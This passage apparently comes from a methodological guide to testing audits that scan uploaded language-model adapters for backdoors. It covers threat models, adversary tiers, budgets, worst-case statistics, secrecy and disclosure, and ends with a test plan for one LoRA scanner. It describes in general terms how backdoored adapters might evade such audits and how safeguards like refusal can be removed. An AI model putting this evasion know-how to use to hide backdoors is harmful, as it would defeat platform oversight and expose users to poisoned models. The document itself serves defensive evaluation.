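The test should start from a written threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a claim about a defence is either impossible to disprove or trivially false. One testable claim would be that the audit catches at least 90% of backdoored adapters and flags at most 1% of harmless ones, when the uploader has the audit's complete code and can train 1,000 versions of each adapter.

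Testers should then keep to those terms. If the claim covers only adapters, a tester who gets a backdoor past the audit by altering the base model has found a real limitation but hasn't disproved the claim.

The testers also need to decide in advance what counts as an escape. For the tax model, they might require three things:

- it gives the fraudulent advice for at least 90% of new questions that contain the trigger;
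- it gives that advice for no more than 1% of other questions;
- its accuracy on ordinary tax questions is within two percentage points of an adapter trained honestly on the same data.

Testers should set the required figures before the test, because choosing them afterwards would let them make almost any result look good or bad. A model that passes the audit but misses any of these figures is a failed attempt. A backdoor with one fixed response is easiest to test because a simple program can check for that response. If an AI judge scores vaguer behaviours, such as flattery, people should check a sample of its decisions.

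Tests of safeguards should also distinguish refusals from degraded output, since a model that produces gibberish when asked for help with a crime hasn't refused. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against abliteration, makes this distinction.

### Choosing the adversaries

Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against attackers with no knowledge, limited knowledge and perfect knowledge of it. Because uploaders also learn the verdict of an audit, a test of an auditing defence needs to add attackers who learn from rejections.

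| Adversary | What they know |
|---|---|
| Unaware | Nothing about the audit |
| Partly informed | The published method, but not the trained detector or its threshold |
| Partly informed, with feedback | The same, plus the verdict on each upload |
| Fully informed | The code, the trained detector and the threshold |

Testing should begin with the unaware adversary, since an audit that fails against that adversary will also fail against better-informed ones. It should then move to the fully informed adversary, because if that adversary can't escape, those who know less shouldn't be able to either. Testing adversaries with partial knowledge is useful only when the audit catches the unaware adversary but misses the fully informed one. In that case, it shows how much knowledge an escape requires.

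Carlini and colleagues call success against an unaware adversary the bare minimum, and discourage researchers from citing the 2017 study to justify testing only that case. Most of the audits that read weights or activations have so far been tested only against unaware adversaries.

Each rung also needs several attacks of different kinds. *INSEP* reports that every earlier defence against abliteration was tested against at most one such attack, on at most five base models. Its own tests cover seven defences, five attacks and eight base models. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked, so a few attacks of different kinds may reveal nearly as much as a long list of similar ones.

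### Setting the budgets

Researchers have criticised the common practice of giving the adversary a small computing budget. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs could beat it in a day. Casper and colleagues point out that undoing a safeguard built to resist thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

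A platform might reasonably care how much work an escape takes, because a careless uploader may give up where a determined one wouldn't. Testers should therefore report the escape rate at several budgets, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 training runs. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, they haven't found the limit. They should also say how they measure the budget, since the same attacks can rank differently by training steps, computing time and human effort.

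Verdicts need a separate budget, because an adversary without the audit's code learns only one verdict per upload.

### Choosing the models

The harmless models determine the false positive rate, so they should resemble what people upload. At the threshold for his combined score, Hurtado wrongly flagged two of nine harmless merges, which combine several models into one, and three of 26 ordinary fine-tuned models. These samples are too small to show that merges are wrongly flagged more often, but without merges in the test set, this possible difference would not have shown up. The set should also include compressed models, safety-hardened models and adapters of different ranks.

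The test should also include a variety of bad models. Lelle built a second detector that runs an adapter on prompts with various phrases added. It worked well at first, but one of its two statistics failed completely on a backdoor with a different trigger, a failure that a test with only one trigger would have missed.

Testers should also submit each model in an equivalent version, with its weights rearranged but its outputs unchanged, and count how many verdicts change.

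Finally, the test should hide some audits from the adversaries until they have submitted their final models. If those models pass the audit they were built to evade but fail the hidden ones, a platform has evidence that running several audits is worthwhile. The test should also hide some of the adversaries' models from the audit's designers until the audit is finished. Che and colleagues similarly tested defences with input attacks that none of them had trained against, to stand in for attacks nobody had foreseen. If the designers change the audit after seeing the results, the adversaries need another chance to adapt.

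### Reporting worst cases

Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack on each item before averaging, because an average of each adversary's results can understate how exposed a platform is. Suppose two adversaries each try to disguise the same ten backdoors. One gets the first five past the audit and the other gets the last five past. Each has an escape rate of 50%, but a platform that faced both would miss all ten backdoors, and taking the best attack on each gives a rate of 100%.

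Testers can also deliberately look for the worst cases. A training-time canary is an example that a tester plants in the training data to expose a weakness in the finished model. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) used canaries to test image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. They chose images that a small change could probably push into another category, gave them wrong labels and trained the classifier on them. They then measured how small a change to each image would make the classifier give the correct label.

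With one standard defence, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of images, while the researchers recovered the correct label for 91.10% of the canaries. Part of that gap may arise because restoring a correct label is probably easier than producing a wrong one, since the rest of the training data supports the correct label. Jung and Szyller also report how small a change is enough to make a canary fail (severity) separately from how many canaries fail (coverage).

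This method requires control over training, so an audit's designers could use something similar but a hosting platform couldn't. For example, they could plant behaviours similar to those the audit had barely caught in earlier tests, and report the escape rate for these separately. The distinction between severity and coverage also applies here, because an audit that misses one dangerous backdoor completely has a different problem from one that occasionally misses many minor ones.

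### Strong defence or weak test?

When no adversary escapes, the audit may be good or the adversaries may be bad at evading it. Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack on an image classifier isn't working properly. The equivalent signs for an audit would be:

- Fully informed adversaries escape less often than partly informed ones. Extra knowledge can't make evasion harder, so the informed adversaries must be using it badly.
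- A larger training budget never produces more escapes, even though some models come close to passing.
- Random variations in training get past the audit when deliberate attempts to evade it don't.
- The adversary's models fail the audit even when they no longer need to contain the hidden behaviour. An honest uploader passes most of the time, so an adversary with nothing to hide should too.

The most useful check is to have the same adversaries try to plant the same behaviours without having to pass an audit. If the backdoor works in only 18 of 30 such models, then about 12 of 30 failures in the main test might have happened without the audit and shouldn't be counted as its successes. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying each new attack on a defence that is already known to be broken, or on one built to be weak. If an adversary can't get past a deliberately weak audit, its failure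 against a stronger one is not evidence that the stronger one works.

These checks can reveal flaws in a test, but a test that passes them may still be inadequate. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had begun to treat the signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test, and warned that these signs don't cover every case. Carlini and colleagues similarly warned that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their own, longer checklist.

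### How much a small test can prove

Suppose the adversaries submit 30 disguised models and the audit catches all 30. If each model really had a chance p of escaping, the chance of seeing no escapes would be (1 − p)³⁰. The largest p that keeps this at 5% or more is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

An escape rate of almost 10% is therefore still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. When a test has no escapes, the upper limit on the escape rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials without an escape.

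Even a low escape rate adds up when an uploader can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

Thirty trials without an escape can't rule out an escape rate of 9.5% per attempt, and at that rate the chance of at least one escape in 50 attempts is more than 99%. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.1% or less. Showing that would take about 2,900 trials without an escape, far more than in any test of an audit so far.

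Both calculations depend on the trials being independent, and they rarely are. If one team makes all 30 models with one technique, the 10% limit applies to that technique and is weak evidence about other adversaries. An uploader's attempts are also related. If the audit reliably recognises a technique, 50 uploads that use it may all fail, but an uploader who learns from each rejection may need far fewer than 50 attempts.

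### Should a platform keep its audit secret?

Kerckhoffs' principle in computer security is that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning but allow small secrets, provided the defender can easily replace them if they leak and an attacker can't work them out by querying the system.

An audit that draws fresh random test prompts for each upload meets both conditions. Its designers can publish the method and the range of possible prompts, and the uploader still can't know which prompts will be drawn. Keeping a fixed threshold secret works less well, because the uploader learns a little about it from every verdict. Keeping the trained detector private may not help much either. Carlini and Wagner found that attackers who had never seen a detector's parameters could still evade it, because attacks on a similar detector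 often worked on the original.

Secrecy may still be useful in the short term. A platform judges each upload once, and an adversary who doesn't know about a new audit can't prepare for it. If the details take a year to leak, the audit may catch bad models uploaded during that year. But the platform may not know when they leak. Outsiders also can't check a secret audit's error rates, and people whose harmless models it flags can't challenge the decision.

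A reasonable compromise is to keep some details of the audit private in daily use but disclose everything to the adversaries in the test. The platform can then report escape rates both with the details hidden and with them disclosed, and base its claims on the disclosed rate. If the escape rate is low only when the details are hidden, the audit will only work for a limited time and the platform should plan to replace it.

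### Reporting an evasion

Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen image defences they had broken and offered them code or examples to check. One group never replied to the first message, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked. The researchers then released code for every attack. They also described their reasoning and first hypotheses, because designers had learned little about testing from papers that showed only a finished attack.

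Full release is harder to justify for an audit that a platform is using. The attacks on image defences mostly affected research prototypes, but working code for evading an upload scanner would immediately help the next malicious uploader. Fixing the scanner later wouldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

Researchers who find an evasion could first tell the audit's designers and any platform known to use it, and agree on a publication date with them. The public report could then give the escape rate, the adversary's knowledge and budget, the models tested and how useful they remained, which is enough for readers to judge how much to trust the audit. The code and the evading models could go only to vetted researchers who want to check the result. But then fewer people could find mistakes, and Carlini and colleagues consider releasing code and models one of the best ways to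 catch errors. The argument for withholding them therefore weakens once platforms have replaced the audit.

### A test plan for one LoRA scanner

The adapter scanner by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues is a good candidate for such a test because its perfect score came only from backdoors that nobody had tried to hide from it. Its designers expect that hiding a backdoor from the scanner would make the backdoor less effective, but haven't measured by how much.

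The figures in this plan are examples, and a platform would set its own.

| Part of the test | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | For each base model, the scanner catches at least 90% of backdoored adapters and flags less than 1% of harmless ones |
| What counts as an escape | The adapter passes, gives its fixed response to at least 90% of new prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of others, and stays within two points of an honest adapter's accuracy |
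| Adversaries | All four rungs, with at least three separate teams at the fully informed one |
| Budgets | Results after 10, 100 and 1,000 training runs per adapter; 50 verdicts for adversaries who get feedback |
| Harmless adapters | 1,000 per base model, with varied tasks, ranks and layers |
| Invariance check | The same ΔW stored as a different B and A, which should leave every score unchanged |
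| Hidden audits | The scanner by Pitzalis and colleagues, and a team of people who question the model |
| Controls | The same teams plant the same backdoors with no audit to pass, then try to pass a scanner cut down to a single statistic |

The number of adapters a test needs depends on the claim it has to support. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner catches at least 90% of backdoored adapters, testers need 29 independent backdoored adapters if the scanner misses none, 46 if it misses one and 61 if it misses two. They need that many separately for each base model and rung. To show with the same confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%, they can test 1,000 harmless adapters, of which the scanner may flag at most four.

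The testers should train most of the harmless adapters themselves, copying the settings that real uploaders use, because a downloaded adapter might contain a backdoor nobody has found. The settings should include several choices of layer. The designers' main test used rank-16 adapters at one layer, and in a side experiment the separation between harmless and backdoored adapters depended much more on the layer than on the rank.

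The test should start with adversaries who are unaware of the audit and use new triggers, because this part takes the least work. The designers' own test, in which the scanner caught all 50 backdoored adapters for each base model, already supports the 90% figure for the two triggers they used. But an earlier version of the scanner did no better than guessing on unfamiliar kinds of backdoor. If the current version also fails on new triggers, the testers can stop before the more demanding stages.

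If the scanner passes, the fully informed teams attack it next. If they evade it within ten training runs, a platform could still use it to find careless uploaders but should not treat a pass as evidence that a model has no backdoor. If they evade it only after 1,000 runs, or only with backdoors that barely work, the scanner has at least made attacks harder, and the platform can compare that difficulty with what an attacker stands to gain. If three competent teams never evade it and the controls all work as expected, the scanner will have passed a test that none of the weight-reading audits has yet undergone.
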